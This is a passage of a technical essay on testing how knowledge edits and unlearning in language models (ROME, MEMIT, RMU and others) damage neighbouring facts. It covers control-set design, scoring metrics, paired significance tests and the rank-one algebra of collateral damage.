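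Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, found the same weakness in newer and larger models. In an example close to the one used here, they used ROME to edit GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in New York. The edited model tended to put the Pyramids in New York as well if the tower appeared earlier in the text. They call this specificity failure and trace it to the model attending too much to the edited subject. They tested 1,683 facts, changing one at a time, so accumulated edits can't explain the damage.

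Testing ROME with only ordinary neighbourhood prompts would have missed most of its side effects. GPT-J's score on those prompts barely changed, from 82.43% to 80.26%, but when the edited statement was placed in front, the score fell from 61.99% to 30.42%. The size of this second drop varied between models. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 64.25% to 52.21%, while GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, fell from 58.34% to 8.84%.

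All these edits replaced one answer with another. A removal provides no new statement to put in front of the control, so a tester has to adapt the method. The tester can mention the tower without its location, as in "The Eiffel Tower is a famous landmark. The Louvre is located in the city of". The extra sentence shouldn't contain "Paris", because that would give the model the answer. If the edit trained the model to refuse, the tester should check whether the refusal spreads to the Louvre, much as "Rome" spread to Obama's birthplace. The tester also needs to run the same prompts on the unedited model, because context alone can lower the score.

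### Other facts about the same subject

Controls in the top tier of the table always contain the edited subject, so they should be sensitive to the same problem. Wang and colleagues' results are even worse on these controls. On GPT-J, ROME reduced the score from 79.73% to 11.94%. In one of their examples, the model completed "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". On these prompts, the edited model gave the edit's new object an average probability of 48.4% and the right answer 3.3%. ROME also cut the score from 92.66% to 29.38% on Llama 3 and from 83.76% to 15.11% on GPT-NeoX. MEMIT and PMET, a related editor, more than halved the score on all three models.

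Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Also Knows*, observed this independently. When ROME changed the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to Britain, the model's answers about his wife and his other relationships also became British. They argue that ROME ignores the relation because it edits at the last token of the subject's name, before the model has processed the words that say what the question is about. (In "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the relation comes after the name.) They developed an alternative, RETS, which edits at the last token of the relation. That creates the opposite risk, that everyone's citizenship becomes British, so RETS includes a term that protects prompts with the same relation and other subjects. These are their results on GPT-J, in percent:

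| Editor | Paraphrases with the new answer | Other subjects preserved | Other relations preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 83.7 | 100.0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 47.4 | 80.1 | 89.1 |
| ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| RETS without protection for other subjects | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |

ROME looks nearly harmless on other subjects, so a test on those alone would miss the serious damage it does to other relations. The unprotected version of RETS scores best on other relations but spoils about three quarters of the answers about other subjects. RETS with the protection is a compromise between the two, but it does worse on paraphrased prompts. Constrained fine-tuning has good control scores because its edits are weak, failing on more than half of the reworded prompts.

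After ROME edits to the same model, Liu and colleagues found that 48.5% of other relations survived, while Wang and colleagues found that 11.94% did. One likely reason for the gap is that they tested different facts. Liu and colleagues built their controls from the model's own top predictions, so the unedited model scores 100%. Wang and colleagues drew theirs from existing datasets, and the unedited GPT-J gave the right answers an average probability of only 8.83%, so an edit could easily make another answer more likely.

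### Testing only what the model knew

A control prompt, like a target prompt, is useful only if the unedited model could reliably answer it. A small model may be unable to name who commissioned the Arc de Triomphe, or may answer correctly with one wording of the question but not another. On multiple-choice questions, it can also pick the right answer by chance.

The first of Farrell and colleagues' two Gemma models answered 560 of 1,273 questions about hazardous biology correctly, or 44%. They then kept only the questions it answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. A model that always chose A would be right in 6 of the 24, so getting all 24 right is good evidence that the model is responding to the content. Only 172 questions passed, about 31% of the number it had answered correctly in the ordinary test.

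They applied the same filter to their controls, which were multiple-choice questions on US history, geography, computer science and human ageing from the MMLU exam. They had already dropped subjects the models did poorly in, such as abstract algebra. Filtering the controls matters as much as filtering the targets, because an edit can't destroy knowledge that isn't there. If a tester filtered only the targets and the model was guessing on half of the controls, the guesses would hide part of the damage.

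For prompts that the model completes in its own words, the tester can try several paraphrases and keep a fact only if the model gets them all right. For the Eiffel Tower's material, the paraphrases might be "The Eiffel Tower is made of", "The main material of the Eiffel Tower is" and a direct question.

The filter left Farrell and colleagues with 97 control questions for one of their two models and 300 for the other. With 97 questions, each is worth about a percentage point, so small differences between methods mean little. The filter also selects the facts that the model recalls most reliably, which may be the hardest to damage. An edit could leave all of these intact and still harm facts that the model recalled less reliably. It therefore makes sense to test a group of those facts as well, and to track the probability of the right answer instead of counting right and wrong answers.

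### Matching the controls to the target

The controls should match the target in question format and in the rest of the prompt. If the target prompt asks for a one-word place name, a control that needs a full sentence is a harder task. If the target is a multiple-choice question, it is important to shuffle the options in the controls too. After RMU, Farrell and colleagues' first Gemma model chose option A on 62% of questions, compared with 25% before. A control question whose right answer was A could seem to show surviving knowledge when the model had only developed a preference for that letter.

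The context of the prompts also needs matching. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, showed that a preceding sentence can bring back the answer that an edit had replaced. In one example, an edit makes Tim Cook an employee of Amazon, but a preceding question about the iPhone leads the model back to Apple. With MEMIT, 90.9% of edits succeeded without any context, compared with 72.7% when the preceding sentence contained a rare word connected to the original answer.

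Context can therefore make the target reappear, and CounterFact+ showed that it can also make the controls fail. Adding context only to the control prompts will make the edit look effective but destructive, while adding it only to the target prompts may make the edit look precise but weak. Testers can avoid this by running both kinds of prompt with and without context, which requires four sets of scores instead of two.

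Even a careful set of control prompts covers only a small part of what the model knows. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, try to test more of it by adding random noise to the vectors that represent a prompt's words. Each noisy prompt stands for an unnamed point near the original fact. They run it through the model before and after the edit and compare the internal states at the last token, where a score of 100 means no change. After editing with AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL scored 70.08 on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, down from 78.72, while the internal states scored only 67.70. The method finds changes that no one thought to write a prompt for, which makes it a useful supplement to the six tiers. But an internal state can move some distance without changing any answer, and because nobody can say which fact a noisy prompt represents, the method can't show whether a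 specific fact, such as the Louvre's location, has survived.

### Keeping the test controls out of the edit

The retain set protects other knowledge during the edit. If the control prompts also come from it, a good score shows only that the protection worked on those texts. The model may still place the Louvre in Paris because the retain set included it, but now place Notre-Dame, which was not included, in Rome.

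This overlap is sometimes easy to miss. ROME has no retain set in the usual sense, but its search for the new value penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "{subject} is a". "The Eiffel Tower is a" is therefore a poor control for ROME, though it seems a natural test of whether the model can still identify the tower. ROME also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to limit interference with other stored facts, so news or fiction is a more independent test of performance on ordinary text than Wikipedia.

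The same question applies to RETS, whose protective term uses prompts with other subjects. Without that term, its score on other subjects fell from 65.5% to 23.7%. The 65.5% score is fair evidence only if the test subjects differ from those in the protective prompts. Liu, Chen and colleagues' editing module trains the model to stay stable on noisy prompts, which they generate on the same principle as the prompts in their benchmark, so a gain on that benchmark is less convincing than a gain on CounterFact.

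Farrell and colleagues used different data to make the edits and to measure their side effects. They used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to choose which internal features to suppress, and the RMU edits they compared against used it as the retain set. They measured side effects on MMLU questions and on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages.

Choosing the edit strength can also spoil a control set. If a tester tries ten values of α and keeps the one with the best control score, that score will be too high, because it was partly luck that made it the best. Testers can avoid this by using three separate sets, one to protect knowledge during the edit (the retain set), one to choose the settings, and one only for the final test. It is safer to divide the sets by subject than by prompt, because different prompts can test the same fact, such as "The Louvre is in Paris" in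 the retain set and "Where is the Louvre?" in the final test.

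## How should the survival of control knowledge be scored?

Suppose an edit has removed the Eiffel Tower's association with Paris, and the tester now runs the control prompt "The Louvre is located in the city of". These are invented probabilities for the next token, where every token in the last row is below 1%:

| Next token | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 80% | 30% |
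| the | 8% | 8% |
| France | 4% | 4% |
| Lyon | 2% | 50% |
| Rome | 1% | 2% |
| All others together | 5% | 6% |

The model now answers "Lyon", so the edit has done some damage. But on this prompt, the model fails by one commonly used score and passes by another, and by a third its prediction is completely unchanged.

### Scores that use a correct answer

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three usual ways to score controls against an answer listed in a dataset. In the formulas below, *x* is a control prompt, *y* is its listed answer, *N* is the number of prompts and *P* is the edited model's probability. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

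Exact-answer accuracy is the share of the *N* prompts *x* on which the edited model *f* writes the listed answer *y* word for word, or (1/*N*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*) = *y*]. The model in the table fails on the Louvre because it writes "Lyon". It would also fail if it wrote "the French capital", even though that is correct.

Token accuracy is more lenient. The tester feeds the prompt *x* and the correct answer *y* to the model and checks, for each answer token, whether the model ranks it first given the correct tokens before it. The score is the share of answer tokens that pass, or Σ 1[*y*ₜ = the most likely token under *P*(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)] divided by the total number of answer tokens. Suppose the right answer is "Illinois Institute of Technology" and an edit has made the model say "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The model gets the first word wrong, but once the tester supplies "Illinois",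 it can predict "Institute", "of" and "Technology". It scores 75% (counting each word as one token) even though it no longer gives the right answer.

The preference score is used for CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. For an edit whose new answer is *y*\*, the score is (1/*N*) Σ 1[*P*(*y* | *x*) > *P*(*y*\* | *x*)]. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the Louvre prompt passes because "Paris" at 30% is still more likely than "Rome" at 2%. The probability of "Lyon" doesn't affect the score. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also report the size of the lead, *P*(*y* | *x*) − *P*(*y*\* | *x*). Here it would fall from 79 to 28 percentage points, which would reveal some of the damage.

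For answers longer than one token, the tester also has to decide how to combine the tokens' probabilities. Liu and colleagues describe one version of the preference score that multiplies them and another that averages them. Multiplying tends to favour short answers, which matters if the test compares "Rome" with "New York City".

### Why the preference score doesn't fit a removal

A removal has no *y*\*, so the tester would have to choose a rival answer, and that choice can determine the result. In the table, "Paris" scores higher than "Rome" but lower than "Lyon".

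If the edit trains the model to refuse, a refusal is a sensible alternative to compare with the correct answer. For other removals, the tester could list cities before the edit and require "Paris" to be more likely than any other city on the list. Requiring "Paris" to be more likely than every other token is stricter, but the model would fail if its most likely continuation changed from "Paris" to "the", even if it went on to write "the French capital".

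Tracking the probability of the correct answer, as suggested in the previous section, doesn't require a rival answer for comparison. For the Louvre, that probability fell from 80% to 30%. This measure also gives partial credit to a model that has become less certain but still answers correctly.

### Scores that compare the edited model with the original

Other scores compare the edited model's predictions with those of the unedited model, *P*₀, on the same prompt, without using a correct answer.

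KL divergence compares the two whole distributions by summing *P*₀(*w*) log(*P*₀(*w*)/*P*(*w*)) over every token *w* in the vocabulary. It is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. The Louvre example gives about 0.70 with natural logarithms, if the last row counts as a single token. Most of that comes from the fall in "Paris", because the formula weights each change by the probability the unedited model gave the token.

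A KL of 0.70 is hard to interpret, so Liu and colleagues also propose top-*k* overlap. The tester lists the *k* most likely next tokens before and after the edit and calculates the share that appear in both lists. If the lists are *S*₀ and *S*, the score is |*S*₀ ∩ *S*| / *k*. With *k* = 1, the average score across prompts is the share of prompts whose most likely next token stayed the same.

The Louvre prompt scores 0% on top-1 overlap because "Lyon" has replaced "Paris" as the most likely token. It scores 100% on top-5 overlap because the five most likely tokens are the same and their order doesn't count. A larger *k* makes the score less abrupt, but it can hide a change in the answer.

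KL values from different papers are hard to compare. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to total variation, a simpler measure equal to half the sum of the absolute changes in probability (50% in the Louvre example). The median ratio between the two was 1.05. The factor for converting KL into changed tokens varied fourfold across models and texts. The relation was much more stable for a single model on a single text, so KL is safer for comparing several edits to one model on the same controls.

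Felicio's ratio near 1 comes from compression and may not carry over to edits. Compression narrowed the gap between the most likely token and the second most likely about as often as it widened it, whereas an edit pushes particular answers in a chosen direction.

Papers may also average KL differently. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report a value of 0.000018 for ROME on GPT-J when the edited statement precedes the control prompt. On those prompts, the right answer's probability went from an average of 11 percentage points above that of the edit's new answer to 12 points below it. A shift that large requires a KL of at least about 0.026. Their figure is probably an average over all the tokens in the vocabulary instead of a sum, which doesn't affect their comparisons between editors but means the figure can't be compared with those in other papers.

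### How much the choice of score matters

The older scores assume that the unedited model knows the listed answers. Liu and colleagues checked this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 control questions from zsRE, using gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each reply agreed with the dataset. Only about 33% of the replies agreed, compared with 51% on CounterFact.

Even on the zsRE questions where the model agreed with the dataset, its exact-answer accuracy was 0.5%, probably because a chat model tends to reply in sentences. Token accuracy was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the ones where the model disagreed with the dataset. Token accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether knowledge has survived, because it differs by only three points between facts the model has learned and facts it hasn't. The preference score did somewhat better on CounterFact, at 97.6% where the model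 agreed with the dataset and 81.2% where it disagreed.

Liu and colleagues then varied how strongly an editor protects other knowledge. MEMIT chooses a change Δ to a weight matrix *W* by minimising

Σᵢ ‖(*W* + Δ)*k*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δ*k*ⱼ‖²

The first sum makes the keys *k*ᵢ of the edited facts return their new values *m*ᵢ. The second penalises any change to what the matrix returns for other keys, *k*ⱼ, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. They replaced 2,000 facts in one batch at each of five values of λ, which gave these scores on the controls, in percent:

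| λ | CounterFact: exact answer | CounterFact: preference | CounterFact: top-1 overlap | zsRE: token accuracy | zsRE: top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.3 | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1.5×10⁶ | 22.2 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 1.5×10⁵ | 23.8 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 1.5×10⁴ (usual setting) | 23.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 1.5×10³ | 23.1 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
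| 1.5×10² | 23.0 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

On CounterFact, the two older scores varied by about 2.5 points over the whole table, while top-1 overlap among the edited models ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. Someone who saw only the preference score could conclude that the protection term hardly matters. At the usual setting, the preference score fell by less than two points, although the most likely next token changed on nearly a quarter of the controls.

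The zsRE results are stranger, because token accuracy was higher after every edit than before. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same thing with GPT-2 XL, whose zsRE control score rose from 24.69 to 26.32 after editing with MEMIT. Training on thousands of short answers may have made the models reply in the dataset's format. That is more likely than the inserted facts having taught them the answers to unrelated questions.

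Liu and colleagues used Kendall's τ to test whether each score followed the size of the penalised changes. Kendall's τ measures how far two rankings agree (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none and −1 is a complete reversal). Top-*k* overlap had a correlation of 1.00 on both datasets. Token accuracy had 0.60 on zsRE, but they ignored the sign, which was wrong because token accuracy tended to rise as the changes got larger.

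The contrast was weaker in other models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the preference score fell from 85.5% to 68.5% between the strongest and weakest protection, while top-1 overlap fell from 92.4% to 53.8%. The preference score was still less sensitive, but its 17-point drop was easy to see.

### How the rankings of editors changed

Liu and colleagues also compared ten editors on Llama 3. These are the results for five of them, in percent. AdaEdit is designed for continual updates, and RLEdit trains an auxiliary network to produce the edits.

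| Editor | CounterFact: successful edits | CounterFact: preference | CounterFact: top-1 overlap | zsRE: token accuracy | zsRE: top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 89.3 | 100 | 38.6 | 100 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 | 39.3 | 53.1 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 84.1 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 13.8 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 2.6 | 36.7 | 1.7 |

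On zsRE, AdaEdit ranked first of the ten methods on both older scores but eighth on top-1 overlap. On CounterFact, WISE ranked ninth on preference and first on overlap. WISE made few successful edits, though, so its overlap was high mostly because the model had barely changed. AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on zsRE token accuracy but did clearly worse on overlap.

The new scores ranked the editors more consistently across CounterFact and zsRE than the older scores did. The two datasets' rankings agreed almost perfectly for top-1 overlap (τ = 0.97) and fairly well for KL (τ = 0.75), but much less for exact-answer accuracy (τ = 0.28). Agreement for the remaining older score was −0.09, but that score measures preference on CounterFact and token accuracy on zsRE, and two different measures could easily rank editors differently even if neither were faulty. On GPT-2 XL, the agreement for top-1 overlap was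 only 0.47.

New editing papers still use the older scores. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) justify their editor by showing that it approximately limits the KL divergence between the original and edited models, but their main CounterFact comparison uses the benchmark's usual specificity score. On Llama 3, GRACE again scores highest on the controls (78.13%) but makes few successful edits (21.84%).

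### A changed prediction is not always lost knowledge

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores use only the model's prediction immediately after the prompt. This can hide damage. Asked "Where is the Louvre?", a model might answer "The Louvre is in Paris" before an edit and "The Louvre is in Lyon" after it. Top-1 overlap would still be 100% because both answers begin with "The".

The opposite error, counting surviving knowledge as lost, is probably common in the zsRE results. If the unedited model replies "The Louvre is in Paris" and the edited one replies "Paris", the first token has changed even though the knowledge has survived. If the edits did make the models answer in the dataset's short format, this would explain some of the fall in top-1 overlap as well as the rise in token accuracy. The 13.8% for AdaEdit therefore doesn't mean that the model lost 86% of its control knowledge.

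The main evidence for the new scores is how closely they track the size of the changes that the protection term penalises. Liu and colleagues call that size an imperfect reference. Close tracking shows that overlap detects small changes in the model, as almost any reasonable measure of distance from the original model should, but not that those changes matter to someone asking a question.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, separates capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, such as KL. It also uses a measure between the two, the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Control prompts need both a capability metric and a distance metric. After removing an association, a tester could use KL or top-1 overlap to find the controls that changed most, then read the full replies to those prompts and mark them right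 or wrong, accepting equivalent answers such as "the French capital". The tester should also read a random sample of the other replies, since they can contain errors such as "The Louvre is in Lyon".

### Comparing the same prompts before and after

If each reply is marked right or wrong, accuracy can be compared before and after the edit, but a small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* about edits that later training undoes. They divide the number of successful edits that later fail by the number that initially succeeded. The same calculation works for controls.

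Here is an invented example with 400 control prompts:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 340 | 20 | 360 |
| Wrong before the edit | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 345 | 55 | 400 |

Accuracy fell from 90% to 86.25%, a net loss of 3.75 percentage points. The model lost 20 of the 360 facts it originally got right, a gross loss of 5.6%. The gross loss is the better measure of damage because the five facts the model newly got right don't make up for the 20 it lost.

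Could the net loss be chance? A common but wrong approach treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of prompts. That gives a p-value of about 0.10, which most researchers would not count as evidence of a real difference. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the edit had no real effect on accuracy.)

McNemar's test uses the fact that both models answered the same prompts. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version for detecting damage from compression and similar changes. It ignores the 375 prompts whose result stayed the same. If the edit had no tendency to make answers worse, each of the other 25 would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 20 heads in 25 tosses is

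[C(25,20) + C(25,21) + … + C(25,25)] / 2²⁵ ≈ 0.002

where C(25,20) is the number of ways to choose 20 items from 25. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives *p* ≈ 0.004. Kübler and colleagues use the one-sided value, 0.002, because they want to detect only losses. Either is acceptable if the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

The test can work with even fewer changed answers. In a worked example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method fixes eight of 20 answers and breaks one, and these nine changes give a two-sided *p* of about 0.04. Pairing also reduces the number of examples needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and reports that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer examples than a standard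 unpaired formula.

The coin-toss argument doesn't hold if the tester keeps only controls that the unedited model answered correctly, as the previous section recommended for measuring lost knowledge. Those answers can only change from right to wrong, so even random variation would look like damage, and six losses would be enough for *p* ≈ 0.03. The tester should run McNemar's test on all the controls, including those the unedited model got wrong, and calculate the gross loss from those it got right.

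Some answers change even when nobody has edited the model. Kübler and colleagues reran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different software and on different hardware, and between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers switched between right and wrong, which would be about 5 to 11 changes on 400 prompts. Small rounding differences can accumulate and change the output when two options score almost equally. Their benchmarks include some long answers, so the rate may be lower for one-word completions, but a tester can measure it by running the unedited model twice. Using the same software, hardware and settings for the edited and unedited models should keep the rate low.

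McNemar's test also assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose the 20 losses came from five facts, each asked in four wordings, and the five gains came from two facts. Counting facts instead of prompts leaves five losses and two gains, and *p* rises from 0.004 to about 0.45. A tester who uses several wordings should combine the results for each fact into one before running the test.

Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for measurements that aren't simply right or wrong, such as the probability of the correct answer. In the paired version, the tester repeatedly swaps the before and after values of randomly chosen prompts, then counts how often the shuffled data show a drop as large as the real one.

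### Why the average can hide damage near the target

Now suppose that 40 of the 360 known facts, such as the locations of the Louvre and Notre-Dame, are close to the target, and that 16 of the 20 losses are among those 40. The other 320 facts include the chemical symbol for gold and the location of the Colosseum.

| Known facts | Number | Lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target | 40 | 16 | 40% |
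| All others | 320 | 4 | 1.25% |
| Together | 360 | 20 | 5.6% |

The overall figure of 5.6% does not represent either group because it is an average weighted by the number of prompts, and the near facts make up only 11% of the total. Adding another 360 known facts from distant topics, with none lost, would cut the figure to 2.8% without any change to the model. Anyone can therefore, intentionally or not, make an edit look more precise by adding easy controls.

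The p-value of 0.004 doesn't reveal the problem either, because it would be the same if the 20 losses were spread evenly over all 360 facts. It also doesn't measure how serious a loss is. With about 25,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues could detect accuracy losses of well under one percentage point, which might not matter to anyone using the model.

Each tier should have its own loss rate, reported with the number of prompts. Forty prompts give only a rough estimate, and with 16 losses the 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 57%. Even the lower end is far above the rate for the other facts.

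If the tester also wants a single test across tiers, pooling all the prompts may not be the best choice. In simulations, Kübler and colleagues found that pooling several benchmarks was the most sensitive method when all of them got worse. When only one did, it was better to find the benchmark with the largest loss relative to its expected random variation, then simulate how often chance alone would produce a loss that large in any of them. Damage from a targeted edit is more likely to resemble the second case.

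Their suggestion to save time by dropping questions whose results rarely change is risky here. They found that 5,604 of the 12,032 questions in one benchmark gave the same result in ten runs with some randomness added. Dropping them makes sense for compression, which mostly changes answers the model gave with low confidence. But a targeted edit can also overturn an answer the model gave with high confidence, as when "Lyon" replaced "Paris" in the Louvre example, so the near tiers should keep their easy questions.

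### What zero failures can show

If a test finds no losses among 100 distant facts, the edit may still have destroyed up to about 3% of such facts, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a true loss rate of 3%, the chance that 100 independent prompts would miss every loss is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%.

For *n* prompts with no failures, this upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 40 prompts allows a true loss rate of up to about 7%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 prompts with no failures. These figures assume that the prompts are a random sample of the facts being tested, so 299 correct answers about chemistry would not be evidence that the model can still locate the Louvre.

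## Why does removing one association disturb its neighbours?

The weights that help a language model recall where the Eiffel Tower stands also help it recall many other things, so changing them can affect those too. When an edit changes a single matrix, as ROME's does, a little algebra shows which facts the edit affects and by how much. Gradient ascent and training on wrong labels do damage in a similar way. Attention can spread the damage even to facts that should be safe according to the algebra.

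### A weight matrix as a memory

In ROME's key-value memory, multiplying an MLP matrix *W* by a subject's key *k* returns the value *v* stored for that subject. Meng and colleagues read the key inside the MLP at the last token of the subject's name. This key varies a little with the preceding text, so they average it over 50 short random openings placed before the name. They then search for a new value, *v*\*, that makes the model give the new answer.

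Let the columns of *K* be all the keys already stored, and the columns of *V* their values. Assume that *W* minimises the squared error ‖*WK* − *V*‖². Then *WC* = *VK*ᵀ, where *C* = *KK*ᵀ measures how heavily the stored keys use each direction. Nobody can list all the keys in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from Wikipedia text.

The edit needs a new matrix *Ŵ* that returns *v*\* for the target's key *k*\* and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as possible. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, write out the derivation. Adding the condition *Ŵk*\* = *v*\* with a Lagrange multiplier Λ, the usual tool for such constraints, gives

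*ŴC* = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*\*ᵀ

Subtracting *WC* = *VK*ᵀ leaves (*Ŵ* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*\*ᵀ, so the change in the matrix is Δ = Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ. The condition *Ŵk*\* = *v*\* then determines Λ, and the result is

Δ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

This is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which is why the method is called rank-one editing. To see what it does to another fact, multiply Δ by that fact's key, *k*ⱼ:

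Δ*k*ⱼ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × *p*, where *p* = (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*ⱼ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Every other fact moves by the same vector as the target, multiplied by that fact's overlap *p* with the target. The target's overlap with itself is 1, and a fact with an overlap of 0 doesn't move.

The formula explains why other facts about the edited subject are easily damaged. ROME edits at a point in the prompt before the relation, so "The Eiffel Tower is made of" has the same key as the location prompt and an overlap of 1. The answer "iron" is lost unless the new value still contains it. The only protection for such facts in ROME's search for *v*\* is the penalty based on "{subject} is a".

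Facts that share an object with the removed fact are at risk for another reason. If the edit subtracts "Paris", it also weakens a neighbour that stores "Paris", whereas one that stores "Rome" may still return "Rome" after the same change.

### An example in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example shows the problem, though real keys have thousands of dimensions. Suppose the Eiffel Tower's key is *k*\* = (1, 0), the Louvre's is *k*ⱼ = (0.6, 0.8) and the Colosseum's is (0, 1). If *C* is the identity matrix *I*, which gives no direction special protection, then *p* is the first coordinate of each key. The edit therefore changes the layer's output for the Louvre by 0.6 times as much as for the Eiffel Tower, and doesn't change its output for the Colosseum.

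To protect the Louvre, the editor can give its key extra weight, *C* = *I* + 9*k*ⱼ*k*ⱼᵀ. Then *C*⁻¹*k*\* = (0.676, −0.432), and the Louvre's overlap is

(0.676 × 0.6 − 0.432 × 0.8) / 0.676 ≈ 0.09

That removes most of the damage to the Louvre. But the Colosseum's overlap is now −0.432 / 0.676 ≈ −0.64. Increasing the weight on the Louvre without limit gives the last column:

| Fact | No protection | Louvre given extra weight | Louvre fully protected |
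|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower (target) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Louvre | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Colosseum | 0 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

Because the sign is negative, the Colosseum moves in the opposite direction. If the edit subtracts "Paris" from the tower, it adds some "Paris" to the Colosseum, which had no association with Paris before.

This trade-off is unavoidable here because the Louvre's key equals 0.6 times the tower's plus 0.8 times the Colosseum's. Since *W* is linear, changes in their outputs must obey the same equation, so if the tower's output changes by 1, the Louvre's and the Colosseum's can't both stay the same.

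Real models have far more dimensions, which gives an edit more room to leave both neighbours unchanged. It can do this if part of the tower's key points in a direction that neither neighbour's key uses. But a model stores many more facts than an MLP layer has dimensions, so an edit that protects some facts can still shift the damage to others.

The same example shows what happens when an edit gets stronger. Suppose the edit erases the value stored for the tower instead of replacing it, with strength α and *C* = *I*. Then *v*\* − *Wk*\* becomes −α*Wk*\*, and the tower keeps 1 − α of its value. If the Louvre stores the same value, it keeps 1 − 0.6α:

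| Strength α | Left for the tower | Left for the Louvre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.67 | −0.67 | about 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.2 |

At α = 1 the tower's value is gone, so increasing α further only weakens the Louvre's association more. Beyond about 1.67, the matrix pushes the model away from "Paris" for the Louvre too. The point at which the model's answer changes also depends on the rest of the network, so finding it requires measurements.

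### How much do real keys overlap?

Hu and colleagues calculated the overlap *p* between every pair of 128 subjects from CounterFact, at every layer of 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Most overlaps were close to zero, but a few were large. This fits the damage that testers see, in which an edit leaves most facts alone and badly affects a few. Within each model family, larger models had less overlap.

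Some large overlaps are easy to understand. The poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian, had an overlap above 0.95 in the first layer of four models, and 1.00 in GPT-J. An edit to that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also reached 1.00, though different companies make them.

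Hu and colleagues think such pairs are closely related pieces of knowledge. Spelling may be a simpler explanation, since both names end in "ovsky", both products end in ".1", and a key in the first layer probably depends mostly on the last token. ROME and MEMIT normally edit later layers, where the keys contain more information about the whole name. Hu and colleagues also found overlap in those layers, generally more than in the early ones.

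These measurements show that keys overlap, but not that overlap causes the damage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests that more directly. It compares six models that differ in how far training separated biology from everything else. Each has 254 million parameters and was trained on the English Wikipedia. After biology was unlearned to the same degree, the least separated model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the most separated one under two methods, and 1.3 times as much under a third. The data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six, so this is good evidence that shared representations are one cause of collateral damage. But the models are small and the target was a whole field of knowledge, so the factor of four may not apply to removing a single association.

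### What a protection term can do

Liu and colleagues give the general solution for editors like MEMIT, whose penalty for disturbing other keys has the weight λ. For a single edit, if *C* is built from the protected keys, it simplifies to

Δ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / (λ + (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

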